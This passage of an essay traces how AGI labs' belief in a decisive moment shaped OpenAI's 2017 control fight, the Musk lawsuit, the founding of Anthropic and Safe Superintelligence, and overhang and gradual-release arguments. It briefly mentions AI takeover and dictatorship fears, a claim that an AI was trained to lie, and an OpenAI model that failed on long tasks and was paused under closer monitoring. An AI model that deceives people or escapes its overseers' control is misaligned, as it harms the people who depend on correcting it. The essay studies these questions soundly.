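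One could reply that the first builder should therefore be a group that intends to share. The outcome then depends on who is in that group. Under Altman's June plan, a foundation would own the technology, and when it was unclear how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By November, the plan was a board of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders. The board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. This was a sensible safety rule, but it would also have let five people, three of whom ran the lab or paid for it, withhold AGI from everybody else.

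### The 2017 fight for control

The founders could leave the question of control vague while the lab was small, but by the summer of 2017 they had to settle it, because they had decided that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. OpenAI's (2024) post about the lawsuit reproduces Sutskever's email updates to Musk from that June and July. Researchers had learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, so the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that the hardware for AGI would eventually cost less than $10 billion.

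The idea of a decisive moment recurs throughout those emails. Sutskever thought that within as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there was a chance of "waking up to AGI". He wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI is born. Yudkowsky had given the same importance to starting conditions. Seeking such an advantage is hard to reconcile with a belief that safety comes from many parties having equal strength.

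Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that they needed a company that could take investment, but disagreed about who would control it. In late August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the lab, reported that Brockman and Sutskever's one fixed condition was an ironclad guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spreading out after the first two or three years. They were otherwise willing to give Musk nearly full control if he put in five to ten hours a week. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

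The talks resumed anyway. Musk wanted to be chief executive, and text messages between Brockman and Zilis describe him as "fairly non-negotiable" on holding 50 to 60 percent of the shares. On September 13 he proposed a board on which he and his fellow investors would appoint four members and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve members, or to sixteen if the board really ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

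A new member could join the board only if all but one of the existing members agreed, so once the seven seats were full, any two members could block an appointment. Musk's side could therefore have kept its four-to-three majority for as long as it liked. He may never have intended to. He told the others that boards of sensible people almost never come down to a pivotal vote. But his power could have been diluted only with his own appointees' consent.

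On September 20 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed. The two men wrote that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because it had seemed arrogant to think seriously about succeeding. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. But he had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They expected him to keep absolute control when the time came, whatever he intended now. He had also told them that their greatest power was their freedom to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it.

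They then appealed to Musk's own worry, which they shared, that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could design one that ruled this out.

This argument is about what a position would allow its holder to do, so it applies to whoever holds the position. It doesn't require Musk to be a bad man, just as Musk's worry about DeepMind didn't require Hassabis to be one. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman why the chief executive's title mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They questioned their own motives too, admitting that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

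Musk replied within minutes, "Guys, I've had enough," and called the email the final straw. He said they could do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, but he would send no more money until they committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for somebody else's start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Privately, he told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and needed ten days away to think.

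Founders of ordinary companies often fight over shares and titles, and they can usually compromise or buy someone out. The belief that AGI would settle everything made this much harder. No amount of equity compensates people for living under someone else's permanent rule, so Brockman and Sutskever had a reason to refuse terms they had almost accepted the day before. That belief explains Musk's demands less well. In a later post, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI says that he wanted full control because he had suffered from lacking it in the past, and that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. It also says that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. This is a defendant's account of private conversations. If it is accurate, much of what Musk wanted was what a strong-willed businessman might want from any company, and only the remark about his children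 reflects the idea of a singleton.

### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

Musk's fear of Google grew over the winter. On January 31, 2018, the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Within two hours, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that, without immediate and dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

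Brockman replied that evening with a plan for expansion. He wanted custom hardware, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. But he also wanted to keep what he called the moral high ground. OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety, he wrote, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". It should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook and refuse to destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end. The Cold War slogan meant that life under communism was preferable to nuclear war, and Brockman used it to mean that a Google victory was preferable to a catastrophe.

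In his 2015 email, Altman had compared only the possible winners. Brockman added the outcome in which nobody wins, the subject of the missing fifth premise. A rough calculation shows how much this outcome matters. Suppose that Google alone would build AGI with no risk of catastrophe, that OpenAI has one chance in ten of beating it, and that an OpenAI victory would be one and a half times as good. Joining the race then improves the expected outcome by 5 percent, so OpenAI should stay out if the race itself creates more than about a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. Now suppose that an OpenAI victory would be ten times as good, because Google's would mean something close to dictatorship. OpenAI should then join even at a risk of 47 percent, which shows how greater fear of a rival's victory can justify taking greater risks to prevent it.

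Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" in an email meant to persuade a donor, though he may also have meant what he said about safety. His plan required OpenAI to race on hardware and hiring while promising not to be reckless. He thought the lab was on course to solve safety, at least in broad terms, within three years, which made it easier for him to reconcile racing with that promise.

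Musk was not persuaded. The next day he forwarded a note from Karpathy proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow", and called Tesla the only path with any hope of matching Google. The others did not want to work at Tesla. In an earlier post, from March 2024, OpenAI (2024) says that when Musk left, his position was that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. He said goodbye to the staff on February 20. In December he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of mattering was "0%. Not 1%." The same email said, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." OpenAI blacked out the name in its copy, but The Tech Emails Files supplies it from the trial exhibit.

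Musk's forecast was conditional, and OpenAI did go on to raise billions. Still, within five years of his warning, ChatGPT had alarmed Google into merging its two AI groups. This shows that a well-informed insider could be certain that one company was about to leave all others behind and be badly wrong. It does not refute the claim that a lead in AGI would be permanent, since nobody had AGI in 2018. Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in March 2023. The judge in his lawsuit remarked on the irony of his creating such a company despite the risks his lawyers described. His decision is not very odd by the reasoning of Altman's first email, which anyone who distrusts the current leader could use to justify starting a rival.

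### The lawsuit and the evidence of motive

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had taken a charity to which he gave $38 million and, with Microsoft's help, turned it into a business to enrich themselves. After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, on May 18, 2026, that he had brought his claims too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

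So no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the decision was substantive because Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). A ruling on the merits, which would have concerned whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, would not have settled what the founders privately thought about Google. They could have kept or broken such a trust whatever they thought.

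The emails are better evidence than the testimony because they were written years before the lawsuit. At the trial, Altman said that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. That claim helped his defense against Musk, who had wanted control. But Brockman and Sutskever had made the same argument in 2017, and even before OpenAI existed, Altman had argued for getting to AGI before Google.

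When Altman emailed Musk in May 2015, he was seeking the support of a rich man who had tried to keep DeepMind away from Google. He would have been foolish not to mention Google, whatever he privately thought. The email shows that he expected the argument to persuade Musk, but it is weaker evidence that the argument motivated Altman himself.

Both sides have also presented the record selectively. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. In the longer call notes that OpenAI published in reply, he asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic" and also a corporation. OpenAI has been imprecise too. According to a heading in its December 2024 post, Musk predicted certain failure in January 2018 "unless we merged into Tesla". The email printed below the heading doesn't propose a merger, and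 it names a major expansion of OpenAI as one of two ways forward.

The risks people took are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements are. When Brockman and Sutskever sent "Honest Thoughts", Musk was by far the lab's most important donor, and they wrote that they had kept quiet until then for fear of losing him. He stopped his funding the same afternoon. People do not usually take that kind of risk over a danger they consider imaginary, so their fear of an AGI dictatorship was probably real. Their admission that thinking about their own equity had also kept them quiet is credible for a similar reason, since it did them no credit with either recipient.

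## Why Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were founded

The founders of OpenAI started the lab because they did not trust Google to lead. Within a decade, two groups of OpenAI researchers had left to start their own labs. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded Anthropic in 2020 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. One reason, according to Fortune, was their concern that OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products. Sutskever helped to oust Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

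Amodei and Sutskever both still expected AI to go through a critical period. Amodei concluded that a careful company should be at the frontier of AI development throughout that period, selling products and influencing its rivals. Sutskever first planned to stay out of the market until he had built superintelligence.

### A reason to build frontier models

The fullest early account of Amodei's side is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It starts from "scaling laws", which several of the founders had worked out in 2019 and which show that a language model improves by predictable amounts with more data, more computing power and a larger network. The same people then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By 2023 they thought that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within ten years, and that using AI in AI research could make the change especially fast.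 They also thought that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe.

MIRI accepted all this and stayed out of the business, but Anthropic went in because it thought the safety research it wanted to do required frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety techniques don't work on small models at all, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. And if large models turned out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only experiments on them would produce compelling evidence of it.

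Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe. If safety proved fairly easy, its work would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner. If safety was hard but achievable, the company would find safe ways to train models and spread those methods. If safety was close to impossible, its job would be to prove that and "sound the alarm", so that others could stop dangerous systems from being built. A company that depends on selling AI would find it hardest to speak up in this last case, and Anthropic acknowledged that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

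This belief is weaker than the one behind OpenAI. Anthropic thought the arrival of such systems could be a "pivotal moment", but its argument doesn't require any one group to win. A lab could do all this research from second or third place, as long as it didn't fall far behind.

Anthropic admitted that training strong models might speed up development of the technology it feared, but said that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying outdated systems. It said it generally did not publish work that merely made AI more capable, and that it had used its first Claude model for safety research before offering it to the public.

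In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive because it left out incentives. The founders, investors and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster, and he thought a claim that they would resist it needed a much longer defence. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) offers an answer to that last question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract good researchers, so competitors have a reason to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei calls this the "race to the top".

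His main example is from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the story, but such pressure is plausible in an industry where a few hundred researchers can choose their employer.

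Amodei says the phrase means leading by example. He explicitly rejects reading it as a plan for "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", though it sounds like one. The two plans call for different conduct, because a rival copying a lab's methods is a success for a lab trying to set an example but a loss for one trying to arrive first. Setting an example also requires rivals who are still in business and paying attention.

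Anthropic may be setting an example for other American companies, but Amodei does care who is first when the rivals are authoritarian states. In the same essay, he rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

He also concedes that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

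The harm from losing time depends on how much is left. Suppose that what matters is the total amount of safety work finished before a critical period ten years away. If Anthropic's presence brings that period forward by two years, the field has to work 25 percent faster to finish the same amount. If the period is only five years away, losing two years means the field has to work 67 percent faster.

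Anthropic could object that research on weak models teaches little about strong ones, so getting strong models sooner would mostly mean losing years in which research is less useful. That may be right, but it makes the time between the first models useful for this research and the first dangerous ones more important, and a leading lab that speeds up the field shortens that time too.

Amodei believes Anthropic's record validates the strategy as a whole. He says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, and by November 2026 he was proposing laws to slow frontier AI development.

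### What Anthropic told investors

In April 2023, a month after *Core views*, TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck that Anthropic had prepared for investors. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reports that Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. The company planned to build a "frontier model", provisionally named Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. This would require spending a billion dollars over 18 months.

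According to TechCrunch, Anthropic also told investors in the deck that such models could begin to automate large portions of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The quoted passage expresses the belief in a decisive moment and gives dates for it, but doesn't explain why the lead would last. A cycle is presumably one generation of models. The reason could be purely commercial, in that each generation costs much more than the last, so only companies that earn money from one can afford the next. AI that improves AI would also make the lead last, and Anthropic described Claude-Next as an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". By this it meant constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges its own answers against written principles. In *Core views*, Anthropic had presented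 the same method both as safety research and as an early sign of AI speeding up AI development.

The planned model was less of a leap than it sounded. Anthropic was seeking a billion dollars to roughly match the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Anthropic estimated that training its model would take on the order of 10^25 arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had taken about twice as many, with a wide margin of error.

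The deck still dismayed many people who worried about AI risk, because they had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier. Some had inferred this from the company's public caution. There were also second-hand reports that Amodei had told early supporters, including Dustin Moskovitz, that he was committed to avoiding a meaningful lead. A critic argued that if he had said this while promising investors an insurmountable lead, he had misled one group or the other.

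Others saw no contradiction, because a company can train a model far better than its rivals' and not release it. "Anyone" might also have meant only newcomers. If two companies each have better models they haven't released, and can cut prices whenever a challenger appears, nobody else will spend $10 billion to come third. Anthropic could then stay level with OpenAI while other companies gave up. Another defence was that start-ups routinely exaggerate to investors.

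The critics replied that an investor would naturally take "anyone" to include OpenAI. They also doubted that investors would put in billions if they knew Anthropic had promised never to sell a clearly better product than its main competitor. One person who saw no contradiction pointed out that OpenAI had raised even more while advising investors to regard the money "in the spirit of a donation".

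The published record doesn't show that Anthropic broke a public promise, since *Core views* contains no commitment to stay behind the frontier. The private assurances are harder to judge without their exact wording. But even on the most charitable interpretation, they did little for safety, because holding back a far superior model hides a race without slowing it. A rival who believed that the models of 2025 and 2026 would decide the race had the same reason to hurry whether or not Anthropic sold its best model. In fact, several companies were still competing at the frontier at the end of 2026.

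### The charge that its founders sped AI up

A broader criticism from the same community is about what Anthropic's founders did before they left OpenAI. It relies heavily on *Empire of AI*, journalist Karen Hao's 2025 history of OpenAI. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that its lead would give it time to make them safe. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach.

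The lead gave Amodei less time than he had hoped. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook were soon asking their managers for the resources to build something similar. According to Hao, Amodei's group left when it did because the scaling laws implied that competing would keep getting more expensive. One of the people involved told her that they were "on a clock". The group believed that anyone who waited too long would be shut out, and Anthropic later made the same argument to investors.

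Critics say these founders helped start the contest they later felt obliged to join. They answer the usual defence, that someone else would soon have done the same, by noting that Google's executives did not commit to very large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them, and that Chinese investors held back too. One critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, but admits that the essay making this case is not a balanced analysis.

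The founders have a better defence, based on what researchers call hardware overhang. If AI developers hold back while chips keep improving, someone can later use all the accumulated hardware to scale up very suddenly, leaving everyone less time to adapt. Christiano, who had worked with Amodei at OpenAI, thinks this effect was real and probably outweighed the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. Critics answer that buying chips for AI leads manufacturers to make more of them, and that a company with no interest in safety could use the same excuse.

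Anthropic is open about its founders' part in this, and takes credit for GPT-3 in *Core views*. Amodei's November essay is the nearest thing to a reply to these critics, though he didn't write it for them. He grants that being ahead speeds up the field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but maintains that the company can still leave the world with less risk than if it had never existed. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so his claim is as hard to verify as the critics' guess about ChatGPT.

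### Sutskever's straight shot

Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). Its launch statement described it as a "straight-shot" lab "with one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". According to OODA Loop, Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company "will not do anything else" until it had that product.

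Safe Superintelligence's founders hoped to "scale in peace" by avoiding the pressures of selling products. A lab with customers has to meet deadlines, respond to rivals' releases and assign good researchers to product features. The plan resembles the secluded research centre that Hassabis had imagined, except that nobody expected the rest of the field to join. The founders still meant to improve capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and outsiders had no way to tell whether they were succeeding.

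*OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) recounts an episode from Hao's book in which Sutskever told his team at OpenAI in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He reasoned that governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists would need protection, and he assured the team that going into the bunker would be optional. A researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture".

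The remark comes from the recollections of people in the room, and he may have been half joking. Taken literally, it implies that AGI would have a release date, after which the people who built it would be in danger. It also suggests a weakness in the straight shot. If governments would try to seize AGI from OpenAI, a start-up with a few dozen employees would be an easier target. Governments would also have had less chance to decide what to do, because the start-up would have released nothing earlier.

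Sutskever also had to believe that a latecomer could win. In 2017 he had wanted OpenAI to have an overwhelming advantage in hardware, but his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less hardware than its rivals. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion. In an interview that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, $3 billion would have paid for six or seven months of those experiments.

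Sutskever replied that his rivals had to spend much of their money on serving customers and spread their research over many projects. He also argued that new ideas need less computing power than people suppose. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he had built with Hinton and another student in 2012, ran on two graphics processors. The experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 design that modern language models are based on, used no more than 64. He thought there were now more AI companies than ideas, so a company with a better idea could make up for having less hardware.

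### From "nothing else" to "maybe"

When Patel asked whether the plan was still to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said, "Maybe." He still liked being out of the daily "rat race" of competition, but he gave two reasons the plan might change. First, superintelligence could take a long time. He guessed it would take 5 to 20 years to build an AI that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people. Second, he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, because people would learn things from seeing it work that they couldn't learn from reading essays about it.

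Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed the failures and fixed them. Sutskever answered that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the question was what to release first. He said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect the company's plans.

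Sutskever also no longer expected a single winner. He thought several superintelligences would most likely appear at roughly the same time, and that things could go well, at least for a good while, if the first few cared about sentient life. Patel objected that the first company with an AI that learns like a person could put copies of it into every job in the economy and get far ahead of everyone else. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that it would not happen, because companies would specialise and competitors would follow. Hanson had made a similar argument against Yudkowsky in 2008. Sutskever offered past competition between AI companies as evidence, but Patel's worry was that an AI able to learn any job would break that pattern.

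By the summer of 2026, Safe Superintelligence was behaving more like its rivals. In July it announced an investment by Nvidia. The deal would also give it access to Nvidia's newest systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and was to increase its computing power about tenfold. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion in total and that investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said in late August that a first language model would appear within days. According to FutureSearch, releases rumoured for August and October did not happen.

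Sutskever has spoken more favorably of gradual release, but the company has yet to release anything gradually. The company was also never fully insulated from the market. While it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion, Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever refused, and Gross left for Meta.

### Leads, trust and time

Musk's xAI also began with distrust of the field's leaders. In April 2023, a month after founding it, he told Fox News that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that Page did not take safety seriously. He promised a "third option", an AI devoted to seeking the truth, which he said would be unlikely to wipe out humans because it would find them interesting. He admitted that he was starting late. By July 2026 his AI business had become SpaceXAI, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered its Grok 4.5 model alongside new releases from OpenAI and Meta.

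Founding a lab out of this kind of distrust makes sense only if the founders believe that they can still catch the current leader and that being in the lead will matter enormously later. The belief in a decisive moment therefore encourages new labs for as long as people think the moment is still a few years away. It did so in 2015, 2020, 2023 and 2024, and each new lab gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about.

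The founders also ask for different kinds of trust. Anthropic publishes safety research and sells its models, so outsiders can check at least some of its claims. Musk trusted in the AI's curiosity. Safe Superintelligence asks for the most trust, because outsiders have only the founders' word, and Sutskever himself argued in 2017 that good intentions don't protect against someone who holds absolute control. He still seems to worry about this, as he told Patel that it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how.

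Amodei's race to the top would take months or years, because researchers have to choose between employers, and rivals have to notice that they are losing researchers and change their practices. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would leave no time for this. Safe Superintelligence's straight shot makes more sense in a sudden takeoff, when a lab would learn little from selling weaker systems. If progress is gradual, a lab that releases nothing has to pay its researchers for years while its competitors earn money and learn from their users.

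## How labs revised the belief as progress turned out gradual

By early 2023 OpenAI had been selling access to its language models for more than two years, and rivals had matched them within months. AGI had not arrived overnight. That February Altman published a strategy that fitted this experience, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wanted the company to release a series of ever stronger models and learn from each one, so that the world would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right", the kind OpenAI's founders had been preparing for.

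Altman still believed there would be a critical period. He expected even a transition that began slowly to go quickly in its final stages, and he warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do terrible harm. But he now saw the years before those final stages as a time to practise in public.

### Why arriving sooner might be safer

Altman separated two questions that people often conflate: how soon AGI will arrive, and how quickly it will then lead to far more powerful systems. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon ("short timelines") and a slow takeoff. Altman thought a long wait would make a slow takeoff less likely, even though the two together would give everyone more time. He also thought coordination would be easier if AGI came soon. He didn't explain why, but presumably it was because only a handful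 of companies could then build frontier models.

His main reason, which Anthropic's defenders also cite, was overhang, the danger that unused chips will later allow a sudden jump. If the computing power available for one training run doubles every year, a lab that always uses all of it makes three twofold jumps in three years, and people can study each result before the next arrives. A lab that stops for three years and then uses everything makes a single eightfold jump.

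In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander guessed at the fuller reasoning behind Altman's sentence. If researchers leave many efficient algorithms undiscovered, an AI slightly smarter than people might find them and improve enormously on the computers it already has. Once researchers have found those algorithms, such an AI would need more computers to improve that much, and computers are slow to build and hard to hide.

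According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training runs leads to a later jump only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and developers can then catch up to where they would otherwise have been. If a lab pauses for a year and then resumes at its old pace, its progress is delayed by a year, but there is no jump. A paused lab would probably catch up partway. Labs learn from each training run how to do the next, and sales of one model help pay for its successor, so buying chips can't fully make up for a pause.

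Even a large overhang doesn't by itself justify hurrying, because hurrying also uses up time. Suppose that hurrying brings AGI four years closer and makes the takeoff one year longer. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if people learn more than four times as much about safety in a year of takeoff as in a year before it. That could be true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He thought that studying them to learn about safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

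### Gradual release as a safety policy

OpenAI described its change of mind more openly in early 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AGI to be a "discontinuous moment" when its systems went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the old view, a lab could prepare only by treating weak models with more caution than their power warranted, which was OpenAI's stated reason for initially withholding GPT-2, its 2019 language model. OpenAI now believed that a lab learns to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

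According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. If withholding GPT-2 was a reasonable response to what people knew in 2019, rather than a product of a mistaken belief in sudden jumps, a company that expects gradual progress may still need that sort of caution.

In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), a researcher objected to the word "continuous", pointing out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, however steep. OpenAI expected the coming changes to start within a few years and to make the world differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. Such progress could be continuous and still leave nobody time to react. This is a serious problem for gradual release, which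 works only if people can learn from one model before the next appears.

In July 2026, a small group inside OpenAI was trying out a model trained for very long tasks when the model began to fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the episode had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", its term for releasing models step by step. The episode shows that use can expose faults that testing misses. But the trial was internal and OpenAI could stop it at will, so it is better evidence for small trials than for early release to the public.

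### An argument for gradualism, or for speed

Alexander noticed in 2023 that OpenAI wasn't following its own argument for gradual release. A company that wanted society to adapt step by step would release a model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Its releases were gradual only in that it wasn't saving up years of secret research for one enormous release.

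He also considered a better argument for hurrying, which is that a careful lab with a two-year lead over careless ones should go at full speed now and slow down later. The lab can use up its lead at any time by slowing down. Doing so early would give researchers two more years with harmless chatbots, while waiting until dangerous systems are close would give them two more years with the systems that matter.

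For this to work, the lab must have a lead and keep it, and Alexander thought the record was discouraging. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator. The lab must also use its lead for safety just when that lead is most profitable. Meanwhile, the harm from hurrying is immediate. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected that they had overreacted, but taken at face value, the new estimate left safety researchers with eight years instead of twenty.

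Altman's effort to expand chip production then undermined the overhang argument. In February 2024, a year after his essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion for it. Lovely, in the Substack post *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, pointed out that if a shortage of computing power keeps a takeoff slow, ending the shortage makes it faster. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, recounts that Altman told his critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks predicting failure. Lovely's objection, however, was about what would happen if Altman succeeded.

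The $7 trillion never materialised, but the ambition remained. In August 2025 Altman predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). A year later the company leased a ten-gigawatt campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). By November 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts for computing power worth $730.4 billion, about a tenth of the $7 trillion reported in 2024, according to an investors' tracker described in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

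Chips that serve customers today could run thousands of automated researchers as soon as such researchers are good enough. OpenAI's purchases could therefore create the same risk as an overhang, although a defender could correctly reply that an overhang consists of unused chips and that OpenAI means to use the ones it is buying. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar point about chips used for training, which become free to run many copies of a model once its training ends. Yudkowsky and Soares's site calls Altman's argument an excuse that his hardware spending exposed as "hollow". Altman may have been sincere in 2023 and changed his mind later. But OpenAI did not slow down when the overhang argument no longer favored speed, so concern about an overhang was probably never the main reason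 for its pace.

### A singularity that lasts for years

The leaders' vocabulary changed along with the strategy. When Vinge popularised the singularity in 1993, he thought the human era might end within months or even days of the triggering event. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He predicted that people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s, that wonders would become routine, as they had with chatbots, and that the whole process would look like one smooth curve.

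The changes Altman described in "The Gentle Singularity" were less gradual than the title suggests. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month, which would be 120 times as fast. He wanted developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country held too much of it. This is close to what OpenAI's founders promised in 2015, and it has the same weakness if progress is very fast, because somebody holds the system while developers are still solving alignment.

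Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by telling the audience, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated the line, and that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". The line came after more than two hours of product announcements and also served as advertising. By July Altman was saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. The singularity is much easier to announce as an era than as an event, because if the era can include ordinary product sales, people can't disprove it by pointing to a day when it failed to happen.

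Amodei also came to describe a period rather than a single moment, but his version required more of his own company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote of a turbulent "rite of passage" for humanity. In November he called the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and argued that companies needed to slow down enough to get through it safely. Under the argument for hurrying early, this is roughly the point at which a lab should start using up its lead.

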